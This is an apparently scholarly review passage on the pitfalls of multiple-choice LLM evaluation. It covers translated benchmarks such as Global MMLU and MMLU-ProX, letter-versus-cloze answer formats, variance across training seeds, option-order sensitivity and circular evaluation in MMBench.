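Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt to separate translation problems from cultural ones in *Global MMLU*. They released MMLU in 42 languages, using professional, volunteer and machine translation, and had people label 2,850 of the English questions. The labels showed that 28% of these questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe, and translating them does not change that.

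Researchers ranked 14 models on a sample of questions labelled as culturally sensitive or not, then ranked them again on each group separately. On average, there were 5.7 rank changes on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on the others. This gap is limited evidence of cultural bias because the two groups also differ in size and subject. The other questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall one. There are only about 790 sensitive questions, which makes their ranking noisier. The humanities supply 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the others, so a model that is strong in science but weak in history would change places even if culture had no effect.

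For *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to translate 11,829 MMLU-Pro items into 28 other languages and revise the translations. Other models checked the results, and professional translators rated samples in 15 of the languages. Every language has the same items, so differences in score between languages can't come from the choice of questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the 36 models tested. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

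| Model | English | German | Hindi | Swahili | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 80.7 | 80.4 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 71.9 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 58.6 |
| o4-mini | 73.7 | 73.5 | 71.8 | 66.9 | 24.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 71.5 | 64.1 | 47.8 | 35.2 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7 | 59.8 | 55.4 | 49.0 | 28.5 |

The ranking of models depends on the language. Phi-4 leads Llama by 6 points in English but trails it by 14 in Swahili. Qwen is 1 point ahead of DeepSeek-R1 in English but 22 behind in Wolof, a West African language. Each language has thousands of questions, so sampling error can't explain differences this large. English scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing a model to use in Swahili or Wolof.

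Some of the scores are too low to measure knowledge. Blind guessing on these items would score about 10%, yet Phi-4 scored 8.1% in Wolof and InternLM3-8B scored 0.6%. InternLM3 also scored 0.0% in Czech, but 28.9% in Serbian. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program found no option in many of the answers. GPT-4o scored 59.9% in English but 66.7% in French and 70.4% in Vietnamese, and Wang and colleagues had measured 72.6% for it on the original English test. A problem with answer format or extraction would explain its low English score better than a weakness in English. Multilingual results should therefore include the share of answers that were valid in each language.

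Translation also changes the order of difficulty of the questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* estimated the difficulty of Global MMLU items in seven languages from the answers of 103 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The average rank correlation between two languages was 0.52. It was 0.60 to 0.67 between European languages and higher in science and medicine than in other subjects. Swahili differed most from the rest. Some of that difference may come from guessing, because small models that barely read Swahili will get items right largely by luck, which makes the estimated order partly random. But the study also traced much of the instability to specific items, so benchmark makers can look for items whose difficulty changes far more than is usual for the language and have a native speaker read those first.

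### When the translation is wrong

A translation error can make the answer key wrong or leave a question without a good answer. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found a French MMLU question in which "wrong", in the moral sense, was translated as "faux" (false). A Danish science question asked about stopping time instead of stopping distance. In both cases, a model that had answered the English original correctly got the translation wrong, perhaps because it answered the translated question as written.

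One study had language models mark the errors in 651 machine-translated items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, then compared these marks with the results of eight models. The models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when an item had a marked error, after controlling for whether they had solved the English version. GPT-5.2, whose marks agreed best with those of professional translators, found errors in 63% of cases. If the loss is 6.8 points in each of those cases, this implies a drop of about 4.3 points in the overall score. The agreement with the professionals was only moderate, so both the number of errors and their effect are approximate.

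Thellmann and colleagues also estimated what the scores would have been without errors and found almost the same ranking. Their statistical model uses a single term for the effect of an error on all eight tested models, and the models answered nearly the same items. Removing the errors was therefore bound to raise all the scores by similar amounts and leave the ranking largely unchanged. To find out whether errors change rankings, they would need to estimate the effect separately for each model or test the models again on corrected items.

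Bad translation can also make an item easier. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) shows that translating the stem and options separately can reveal the correct answer through grammatical gender. For example, if a French stem ends in "une", only a feminine noun can follow, so a model can rule out masculine options without knowing the subject. Errors that make items easier may partly cancel those that make items harder, so the average score could look accurate even if many items were flawed.

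### Questions written in the language itself

Questions written natively in each language avoid translation errors, but they are no longer the same questions across languages, so only model rankings can be compared. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 29 models on machine-translated MMLU with their rankings on seven native tests, covering Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, the share of model pairs that two tests rank in opposite order is (1 − tau)/2.

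| Native test | Tau | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 5.5% |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 6% |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | 6.5% |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes | 0.85 | 7.5% |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 9% |
| Estonian exam questions, smaller set | 0.72 | 14% |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 24.5% |

Translated MMLU ranks the models similarly to most of these native tests, but the models range from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters, and almost any test will rank the largest above the smallest. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's translated MMLU score helps predict its native score after accounting for its size and its reading comprehension in that language. It clearly did for four tests. The result was less stable for the Danish tests and the smaller Estonian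 set, which has only 224 questions. For the test of facts about Sweden, the translated score did not significantly improve the prediction.

Local content alone does not make the rankings diverge, since the Norwegian quizzes also contain a lot of it. The Swedish facts test is also the only one with open answers, so its low agreement could come from its content, its format or both. Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which.

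New questions can change a ranking even when the language and subject stay the same. Xiao and Cheng also compared rankings on published items with rankings on newly generated items of the same kind. The correlation was 0.972 over all four benchmarks but 0.862 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.976 for paraphrases of the HellaSwag items. Some of that difference is sampling error.

### Measuring how far the questions have moved

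"Different questions" is vague. Two recent studies have tried to quantify how much questions differ, though neither is mainly about multiple-choice tests.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared sets of real requests to chatbots using several measures, including MAUVE and the Δ-score. Both first turn each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. MAUVE groups these lists into clusters and compares how often each set of texts falls into each cluster. Its value ranges from close to 0 for sets with little in common to close to 1 for sets that are alike. The Δ-score measures how typical a new set of texts is of an old set. It is 0.5 when the new texts are as typical as the old ones, and lower when they are less typical.

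The average MAUVE was 0.96 between random samples of the requests, 0.61 between groups of users, 0.54 between earlier and later months, and 0.05 between places such as California and Paris. The Δ-scores were about 0.47 between user groups and 0.37 between places. The study was meant to cover English requests, but one of its typical examples from Paris is in French, so the shift between places may partly be a change of language.

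To test whether such shifts matter, Seegmiller and Preum trained models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on one set of requests. They compared each with the same model trained on requests like those in the test, using GPT-4o as the judge. The model trained on the first set lost 44% of comparisons across time, 87% across user groups and 88% across places. The shifts between months and between user groups were about equally large by MAUVE, so the distance between two sets of texts can't by itself predict how much worse a model will do. One reason the loss rates differed is that, in the comparisons over time, the model trained on requests like those in the test had also been trained on the older requests.

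Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, derived a limit on the loss for models that take images. They start from mutual information, which measures how much a question reveals about its answer, and define

EMI = I(question; model's answer) − I(question; reference answer)

EMI stands for effective mutual information. Subtracting the second term allows for the fact that some kinds of questions have more varied answers than others. In the simpler of their two theorems, the fall in EMI from familiar to new questions is at most

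H × (√D_image + √D_text) + 8Δ^(1/4)

D_image and D_text are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are 0 when the old and new images or texts have the same distribution. H reflects how uncertain the answers can be, and Δ (unrelated to the Δ-score) limits how far the model's answers differ overall from the reference answers. The theorem assumes that the right answer to a given question stays the same, so it doesn't cover translations that make the answer key wrong. The more general theorem adds terms for changes in the right answer.

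Oh and colleagues tested two LLaVA models, each in 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, on questions that GPT-4 translated into six languages. They combined the translations with easier and harder images. Performance generally fell as the questions or images differed more from familiar ones, and fell most when both changed. For these shifts, the correlation between the estimated fall in EMI and its upper limit was 0.57. The limit is only the largest fall possible, so a large shift may still do little harm.

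Both studies had a language model judge free-form answers, so their results can't be converted into points of accuracy on a multiple-choice test, where guessing, the option count and label preferences also matter. Text distance could even mislead on such a test, because replacing "wrong" with "faux" can ruin an item while barely changing the text of a French test. A perfect translation into Swahili would change every word without damaging any item.

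### Separating a language effect from a format effect

When a model scores lower on a multiple-choice test in another language, it may know less in that language, or it may have trouble with the list of options. Testers can separate these by giving the model the same items in both languages, with and without options. The quantity of interest is a difference between two differences:

format effect = (M_English − M_other) − (O_English − O_other)

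M is chance-corrected accuracy with options, and O is the share of open answers that are correct. Suppose M falls from 90% to 60% in the new language. If O falls from 70% to 40%, the format effect is zero, because both scores fall by 30 points. If O falls only to 65%, the format effect is 25 points, and most of the loss with options comes from handling the options in that language. Repeating this with several sizes of the same model would show whether the effect shrinks as models grow.

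Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) came closest to this design in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* They wrote 296 questions from Igbo sources, each in English and Igbo, with and without four answer options, and tested eight models. With options, Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.0% in English and 46.1% in Igbo, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 1.1 points lower in Igbo. People rated the answers to the questions without options on four scales. For most models, ratings for factual knowledge of the culture were not significantly lower in Igbo, but ratings for language quality were.

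This looks like a large format effect, but the open answers are only weak evidence for it. Uzor and colleagues scored them for 59 questions, so they could have missed a moderate drop. The knowledge scores were already low in English and could not drop much further, whereas Llama's score of 99.0% with options could drop a long way. The near-perfect English scores also suggest that the distractors were easy to reject in English.

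The study can't show a clear effect of model size either. The two Llama models differ in release as well as size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B returned nothing for 11,826 of 19,536 multiple-choice prompts, often because its reasoning used up the 300-token limit, and the study counted these empty responses as wrong. Uzor and colleagues could rerun the unanswered prompts with a higher limit only for the 120-billion-parameter version.

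A fixed token limit leaves less room for reasoning in less common languages, because most models split text in those languages into more tokens than the same text in English. In the cloze format, the extra tokens can also lower the options' scores unless normalisation corrects for them. Contamination can also widen the gap between languages, because a model's training data probably contains the English version of a well-known item more often than the Swahili one. Part of the drop in accuracy after translation may therefore come from losing a familiar wording. Testing paraphrased English items as well would show how large that part is.

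Two other studies compare formats across languages, but with incomplete controls. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked the same news questions with and without options. Accuracy was higher with options, by an average of 11.0 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-5's gap in Arabic was 32 points, but that is only about eight questions, since each region had about 25. The results are also grouped by region, so the news stories may differ as well as the language. In *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025), scores in three Southeast Asian languages varied 1.37 times as much between nine models on an open-ended test as on a multiple-choice one, but the two tests contain different questions.

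Nobody appears to have run the full design across several sizes of one model family. The experiment would need several hundred items whose open-answer scores in English are neither very high nor very low, so that the scores could rise or fall. Native speakers would have to check every answer key and mark the open answers in both languages by the same standard.

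## Comparisons across model sizes and training runs

A model that scores 25% on a four-option test may know nothing about the subject, or it may know the answers but be unable to match them to the option letters. Small models and models early in their training often can't do this matching. The same test can therefore mainly measure knowledge in one model and the ability to match answers to letters in another. Size is only part of the reason, because larger models usually also have higher accuracy and more post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason before answering. Most published comparisons of small and large models change several of these factors at once.

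### Letters or option texts

*OLMES* tests each model with both the letter and cloze formats and keeps the higher score. This rule comes from tests of 15 base models (models without post-training) with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, the eight weakest models scored near chance with letters but above chance with cloze. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze.

The amount of training matters as well as size. OLMo-7B-0424 stayed at chance on MMLU when answering with letters until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze score was already above chance. Its letter score then overtook its cloze score. Some small models also handle letters better than larger ones. The 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM2 scored higher on ARC Challenge with letters than with cloze, while six models with about 7 billion parameters scored higher with cloze.

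The rule can still produce a mixed comparison like the one Borchmann found between Llama 2 and Llama 3. For ARC Challenge, it selects a cloze score for Llama 2 7B and a letter score for Llama 2 13B.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the letter and cloze formats on 22 models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models scored on average 24 to 36 points higher with letters than with cloze on ARC, MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. They scored higher with cloze on three tests that ask for the continuation of a text, by 36 points on HellaSwag, 18 on PIQA and 8 on WinoGrande. Lee and colleagues conclude that the type of task determines which format is better, and that this holds across models.

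Their results for individual models show that size and solved examples matter too. The table gives HellaSwag accuracy in per cent for the base models of one family, Qwen3:

| Parameters | Letters, no examples | Cloze, no examples | Letters, five examples | Cloze, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 29.7 | 50.7 | 44.1 | 51.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 29.0 | 63.2 | 60.6 | 63.8 |
| 4 billion | 57.1 | 70.8 | 81.7 | 72.5 |
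| 8 billion | 29.2 | 75.8 | 85.2 | 76.5 |
| 14 billion | 36.1 | 78.9 | 88.9 | 80.0 |

With five examples in the prompt, cloze works better for the two smallest models, and answering with a letter works better for the other three. Without examples, even the 14-billion-parameter model does badly when it has to answer with a letter, probably because the prompt ends in "Completion:" and contains no instruction to answer that way.

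Other differences between models can outweigh size. With five examples, the base version of Mistral Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, scored 82.2% with cloze and 49.5% with letters. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 10 points lower with cloze but 32 points higher with letters. Post-training can also have a large effect. Without examples, the base version of Mistral Small 24B scored 25.2% with letters, and the instruction-tuned version scored 86.3%. Their cloze scores were nearly the same, at 81.0% and 80.7%.

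The large average advantage of letters on question-answering tasks is partly due to a weak cloze set-up. Lee and colleagues gave the model only the question, without "Answer:" after it. On CommonsenseQA, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 31.1% this way but 72.5% with five examples. Its letter score was about 86% with and without the examples, so adding them cut the gap from 55 points to 13.

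Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier to choose the better format for each item, and they attribute the gains to ability that a fixed format hides. On HellaSwag, it raised Llama 3.2 1B from 62.7% to 71.8%. But these gains are poor evidence of hidden ability, because the classifier's inputs include "the index of the answer". This appears to mean the correct answer's position, which could explain the gains. Suppose the model always gives the same letter, which would fit its score of 25.1% in the letter format. A classifier given the correct answer's position can choose the letter format whenever that letter is correct and cloze otherwise. The expected score is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.627, or 72%. The same calculation for PIQA gives 88%, close to the reported 88.4%.

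### Choosing an option before its letter

Robinson and colleagues had described linking letters to options as a separate skill. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for that separation inside two models, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. They used 2,365 ARC Easy items and 100 items that contain their own answer, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?"

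Probes are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a model's internal activity at one layer and one point in the prompt. A probe could identify the winning option from activity in the middle layers just after the last option. At the words "Answer: (", it could do so reliably only in later layers.

Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but left the texts in place to test whether the probes were detecting the option or its letter. In the desert item, the options might now be lettered C, A, D and B, so "arid and parched" is still third but has the letter D. The activity indicated the chosen option's position just after the last option, and its letter just before the answer. This suggests that the models choose an option first and attach the letter later.

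A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues ran each model on two versions of an item with different correct letters. They then took the activity that the probe relies on in one run and copied it into the other. Copying it at the end of the options hardly affected which letter the model favoured, but copying it at the opening bracket before the answer had a strong effect. The late signal therefore helps determine the letter. The early signal does not control the letter directly, and the experiment leaves open how it leads to the late one.

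These results make it plausible that a model could choose the right option and then give the wrong letter, but they do not show this happening in a small model. Both models scored well with letters in the tests by Lee and colleagues, at 88% and 96% on ARC Easy. A direct test would use a model that scores at chance with letters and well above chance with cloze, as OLMo did early in its training. If a probe could identify the right option after the list, the model would be failing to attach the right letter to it. Otherwise, the model may never have compared the options.

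### Variation between training runs

Two models trained from the same recipe can differ by several points on a small benchmark. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. They tested 21 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of each model, up to 210 billion tokens. The table shows the standard deviation (SD) across the ten seeds, averaged over the checkpoints. The sampling error is the standard error from the choice of items, calculated from their 95% intervals. All figures except the number of items are in percentage points.

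| Benchmark | Items | Final accuracy | SD across seeds | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| MMLU, letters | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.4 |

The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times the standard deviation across seeds. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, one in 20 pairs of runs with the same recipe will differ by more than 2.2 points on ARC Challenge, 6.0 on COPA or 0.6 on HellaSwag. Someone who trains one model on each of two datasets needs a larger gap than these before attributing it to the data.

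The variation between seeds is usually smaller than the sampling error because all ten models answer the same items. Someone who only wants to know which recipe does better on this benchmark can ignore the sampling error.

MMLU with letters is an exception, and the models were still close to chance on it. Independent random guessing would have given an SD across seeds of about 0.37 points, but the actual SD was 0.57. One possible reason is that a model that can't use letters tends to repeat one of them, so its score depends on how many correct answers happen to have that letter. The cloze scores varied less than half as much and also rose more steadily during training. Madaan and colleagues found a rank correlation between score and training time of 0.95 for cloze and 0.09 for letters. They therefore recommend cloze for comparing training recipes at an early stage.

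### Signal, noise and continuous scores

Another way to reduce noise is to record the probability the model gives the key, not just whether it chose it. Suppose a model gives the key 49% and the best distractor 51%. A little more training may swap the two, which changes the item's accuracy from 0 to 1 but raises the key's probability by only 2 percentage points. If 50 of 1,000 items are this close and come out right or wrong at random, this alone gives accuracy a standard deviation of 0.35 points, compared with about 0.007 points for the average probability of the key.

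A steadier score is only useful if it still separates models. Madaan and colleagues divided the average score of their ten models by its standard deviation and found a much higher ratio for probabilities than for accuracy. But this ratio counts the part of the score that comes from chance as signal. With MMLU letters, the average probability was 25.1%, almost exactly chance, yet its ratio was 348. Subtracting chance from the averages gives a different picture:

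| Benchmark | Accuracy ÷ SD | Probability ÷ SD | Accuracy above chance ÷ SD | Probability above chance ÷ SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 39 | 662 | 14 | 46 |
| ARC Challenge | 46 | 382 | 17 | 26 |
| PIQA | 199 | 1,641 | 70 | 53 |
| HellaSwag | 608 | 1,921 | 391 | 226 |
| MMLU, cloze | 303 | 678 | 101 | 50 |
| MMLU, letters | 52 | 348 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The last two columns assume that the options' probabilities add up to 1, as the averages suggest. By this measure, probabilities are clearly better only on the two smallest benchmarks in the table, and accuracy is better on PIQA, HellaSwag and MMLU cloze.

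Even distance from chance says nothing about whether two recipes get different scores, and results from a single recipe can't settle that. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, therefore defined signal using a group of models trained with similar amounts of compute:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score of the models

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints / mean score of those checkpoints

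Dividing signal by noise largely cancels the means, so high scores do not by themselves raise the ratio. Heineman and colleagues tested the ratio on models trained on 25 different datasets. They compared it with decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that small models rank in the same order as models with 1 billion parameters. Across benchmarks, decision accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio but correlated only weakly with signal or noise alone. They chose the definition of signal that gave the highest correlation out of more than 20, so 0.79 is probably a little too high, although many of the other definitions gave similar results.

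Researchers can estimate noise between training runs from the last checkpoints of a single run, which takes less compute than repeated training. Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more noise between the last checkpoints also had more noise between runs (R² was 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). On ARC Challenge, scores for models of this size spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. Averaging the last few checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised decision accuracy by 2.4 points on the average of 30 benchmarks.

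Using fewer questions can also help. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than all 57 subjects. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with many labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven would be expected there by chance.

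Their continuous score is bits per byte, which is −log₂ P(text of the key) divided by the number of bytes in that text. Lower values mean that the model finds the right answer more probable. The table compares it with accuracy for 1-billion-parameter models, with 150-million-parameter models making the predictions for decision accuracy:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, accuracy | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy (%), accuracy | Decision accuracy (%), bits per byte |
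|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 |

This is stronger evidence for continuous scores than the ratios from ten identical recipes. But decision accuracy, as Heineman and colleagues define it, uses the same score for the small and the large models. The last column shows that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones, but a developer may care more about which large model answers more questions correctly. Bits per byte also does not take the distractors into account. If the probabilities a model gives to "arid and parched" and "lush and tropical" rise equally, its score improves, although it is no better at choosing between them.

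### When progress looks sudden

Accuracy can also make steady improvement look like a jump, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear only in large models. Suppose five models of increasing size give the correct answer to an item probabilities of 24%, 28%, 32%, 36% and 40%, while the most likely wrong answer stays at 34%. The correct answer's probability rises evenly, but the first three models get the item wrong and the last two get it right. The accuracy of the whole test will jump if most items switch from wrong to right at about the same model size, and rise gradually if they switch at different sizes.

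Benchmark items usually vary widely in difficulty, so a jump in overall accuracy needs some reason why a model would start answering many of them correctly at about the same time. The reason could be that the model has learned to answer with option letters, since every item in the letter format depends on that skill. Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model whose MMLU score in the letter format jumped at about 800 billion tokens and then overtook its score in the cloze format. The probability of the correct answer, which is a continuous measure, jumped along with accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the jump.

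OLMo's cloze score was above chance before its letter score began to rise, which suggests that a model can have some of the relevant knowledge before it learns to answer by letter. OLMo began to use letters at about 400 billion tokens, half as many as the larger model needed. Testers therefore can't use a fixed number of parameters or tokens to decide when to switch formats. Because the two models had different training data, the comparison doesn't show that larger models learn letters later.

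For fully trained models, the format affects scores more than it affects the broad ranking. Across 70 models, MMLU scores in the letter and cloze formats had a correlation of 0.92, but Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% with letters and 60.6% with cloze.

### Order and a fifth option in 61 models

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. They ran most of the multiple-choice benchmarks three times, once with the options in their original order and twice with the order shuffled. They measured order effects by the spread between the highest and lowest of the three scores. They report that smaller models tend to have larger spreads, but that the scores of some of the strongest commercial models also change with the order.

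As with the chat models that Ok and colleagues tested, some of this spread can come from random decoding instead of order. Warner and colleagues checked this for three leading models on M-ARC, a small medical benchmark:

| Model | Spread with shuffled options | Spread with the order fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

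Fixing the order removed most of Grok 4's spread in scores, so order probably mattered more for this model than random decoding did. However, the highest and lowest of a few scores on a small benchmark are noisy, and the differences for the other two models are too small to interpret. Grok 4 ranked third of all the models on the multiple-choice and other automatically scored benchmarks, so high accuracy across many tests does not guarantee that a model is insensitive to order on a particular one.

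The Medbullets benchmark has a four-option version and a five-option version with an extra wrong answer. Warner and colleagues found that the fifth option lowered smaller models' scores more than larger models', and that Grok 4's score fell more than those of the other leading models. They reason that an extra wrong option should hardly affect a model that is confident in its answers.

Guessing alone explains some of this pattern. Going from four options to five should lower the score of a model that knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest by 3.5 points, but lower the score of one that knows 90% by only half a point. Their averages also include runs with shuffled options, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the added option. The experiment that Bayram proposed would do so.

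### Ten answers to the same question

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, left the options alone and simply asked each question ten times. They tested 23 small models, with 2 to 10 billion parameters, and three medium-sized ones, with 50 to 80 billion, and counted a question as consistent if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely token. The table shows results on MMLU-Redux in per cent, with accuracy at the lowest temperature:

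| Model | Accuracy | Consistent at temperature 0.3 | Consistent at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 48.5 | 74 | 34 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 59.0 | 53 | 11 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 64.5 | 79 | 50 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 70.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5 | 98 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 82.6 | 96 | 87 |

Consistency here depends on the temperature and on how strongly a model favours one option. If a model gives two options probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1.0, nine or more of its ten answers will agree about 5% of the time. At temperature 0.3, the probabilities become 79% and 21%, and nine or more answers will agree about 36% of the time.

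Pinhanez and colleagues conclude that limited consistency is mostly a problem of small models, but their data show that post-training also matters a great deal. At temperature 1.0, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B was consistent on 50% of the questions, compared with 11% for the base version, which is the same size. On MedQA, a set of five-option medical questions, a version of Llama 3 8B with further medical training was consistent on 96% of the questions at temperature 0.3, compared with 72% for the base model. The 96% figure is as high as the lowest result for the three medium-sized models on MMLU-Redux, although the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

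Accuracy also does not fully explain consistency. DeepSeek LLM 7B was much less accurate than the Llama 3 base model but much more consistent. At temperature 0.3, BioMistral 7B answered about three quarters of the MedQA questions consistently, but roughly two thirds of those answers were incorrect.

Three medium-sized models are too few to support a general rule, and one of the three results looks odd. Mixtral's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.3 points over the ten runs, which is hard to reconcile with its 99% consistency unless one run went badly wrong. Counting nine matching answers out of ten as consistent would hide such a failure. Pinhanez and colleagues note that larger models may have seen more of the test questions in training, which could make their answers more stable.

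### Separating size from accuracy and training

Each of these comparisons holds some of the differences between small and large models fixed and lets others vary:

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one model | Size and design | Amount of training, accuracy |
| Base and post-trained versions of one model | Size and initial training | Post-training, accuracy |
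| One model at several levels of reasoning effort | The model itself | Length of reasoning, accuracy |
| Base models of one family in several sizes | Family and absence of post-training | Size, accuracy, possibly training data |

Models in the same broad size group can differ in other ways, such as whether they were trained to reason. In the *Medmarks* results, larger groups had higher average scores, but Qwen3 4B Thinking scored above the average of the next larger group. Reasoning versions usually scored higher than the instruction-tuned version of the same model, although the reverse was true in the Ministral family. If reasoning also affects how sensitive a model is to the order of the answer options, a group with more reasoning models will look more or less stable for a reason unrelated to size.

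Warner and colleagues ran two OpenAI models, gpt-oss 20b and gpt-oss 120b, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort raised accuracy on nearly all their benchmarks. Comparing the effect of shuffling the answer options at each effort level would show how sensitivity to option order changes with reasoning effort within the same model. Each comparison would also need repeated runs with the options in a fixed order.

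Accuracy varies in all four comparisons and is the hardest difference to remove. Ok and colleagues found that flip rates fall steeply as accuracy rises, so a larger model may change fewer answers because it is confident in more of them. One solution is to compare a fully trained small model with an early checkpoint of a larger one that has the same cloze score. If the larger model still had a higher letter score or a lower flip rate, knowledge, as measured by cloze, could not explain the difference. The two models would differ in amount of training, so the comparison would have to be repeated with several pairs. Another solution is to compare only items where the two models have similar gaps between their top two options, which would show whether size matters at similar levels of confidence.

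## Experiments on models that take images

On a multiple-choice test, a multimodal model asked to count the apples in a photograph chooses its answer from a list, so its score can depend on the order and labels of the options, as a text-only model's can. Another problem is that the model can answer some questions about images without the image.

### Circular evaluation

In *MMBench*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) introduced a strict scoring rule called circular evaluation for their test of 3,217 questions about images. They ask a question with K options K times, once for each rotation of the options, and count it as correct only if the model picks the right answer every time. In their example, the question is how many apples an image shows, and the options are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The model picks the right number in three of the four rotations, so it scores 0. Averaging over the rotations would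 give it 0.75.

The two rules treat guessing very differently. The table gives the expected score in per cent for four imaginary models:

| Model | Every rotation, K = 2 | Every rotation, K = 4 | Every rotation, K = 10 | Average over rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random each time | 25 | 0.4 | almost 0 | 100/K |
| Always answers A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100/K |
| Picks one option at random and sticks with it | 50 | 25 | 10 | 100/K |
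| Is right 90% of the time in each rotation, independently | 81 | 66 | 35 | 90 |

Circular evaluation removes luck that comes from an option's position, but not luck that comes from its content. With four options, independent random guesses are correct in all four rotations with probability (1/4)⁴, or 1/256. A model that always picks A never passes, because the correct answer is at A in only one rotation. But a model that can't work out the answer and favors one option for its content, wherever it appears, still passes a quarter of the time.

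With averaging, a competent model's score stays steady as the number of options K grows, and the tester can subtract the chance level of 1/K. Under the strict rule, independent guesses almost never earn credit as K grows, but a competent model also has more opportunities to make a mistake. Strict scores from tests with different option counts are therefore not comparable, and the usual correction for chance does not apply to them.

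In the April 2024 revision of the test, Liu and colleagues compared the strict rule with asking each question once. The models are now old, but the results show how much the rule matters:

| Model | Asked once (%) | Right in every rotation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 85.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1 | 76.4 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8 | 79.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 75.8 | 67.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 73.7 | 62.5 |
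| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7 | 2.6 |

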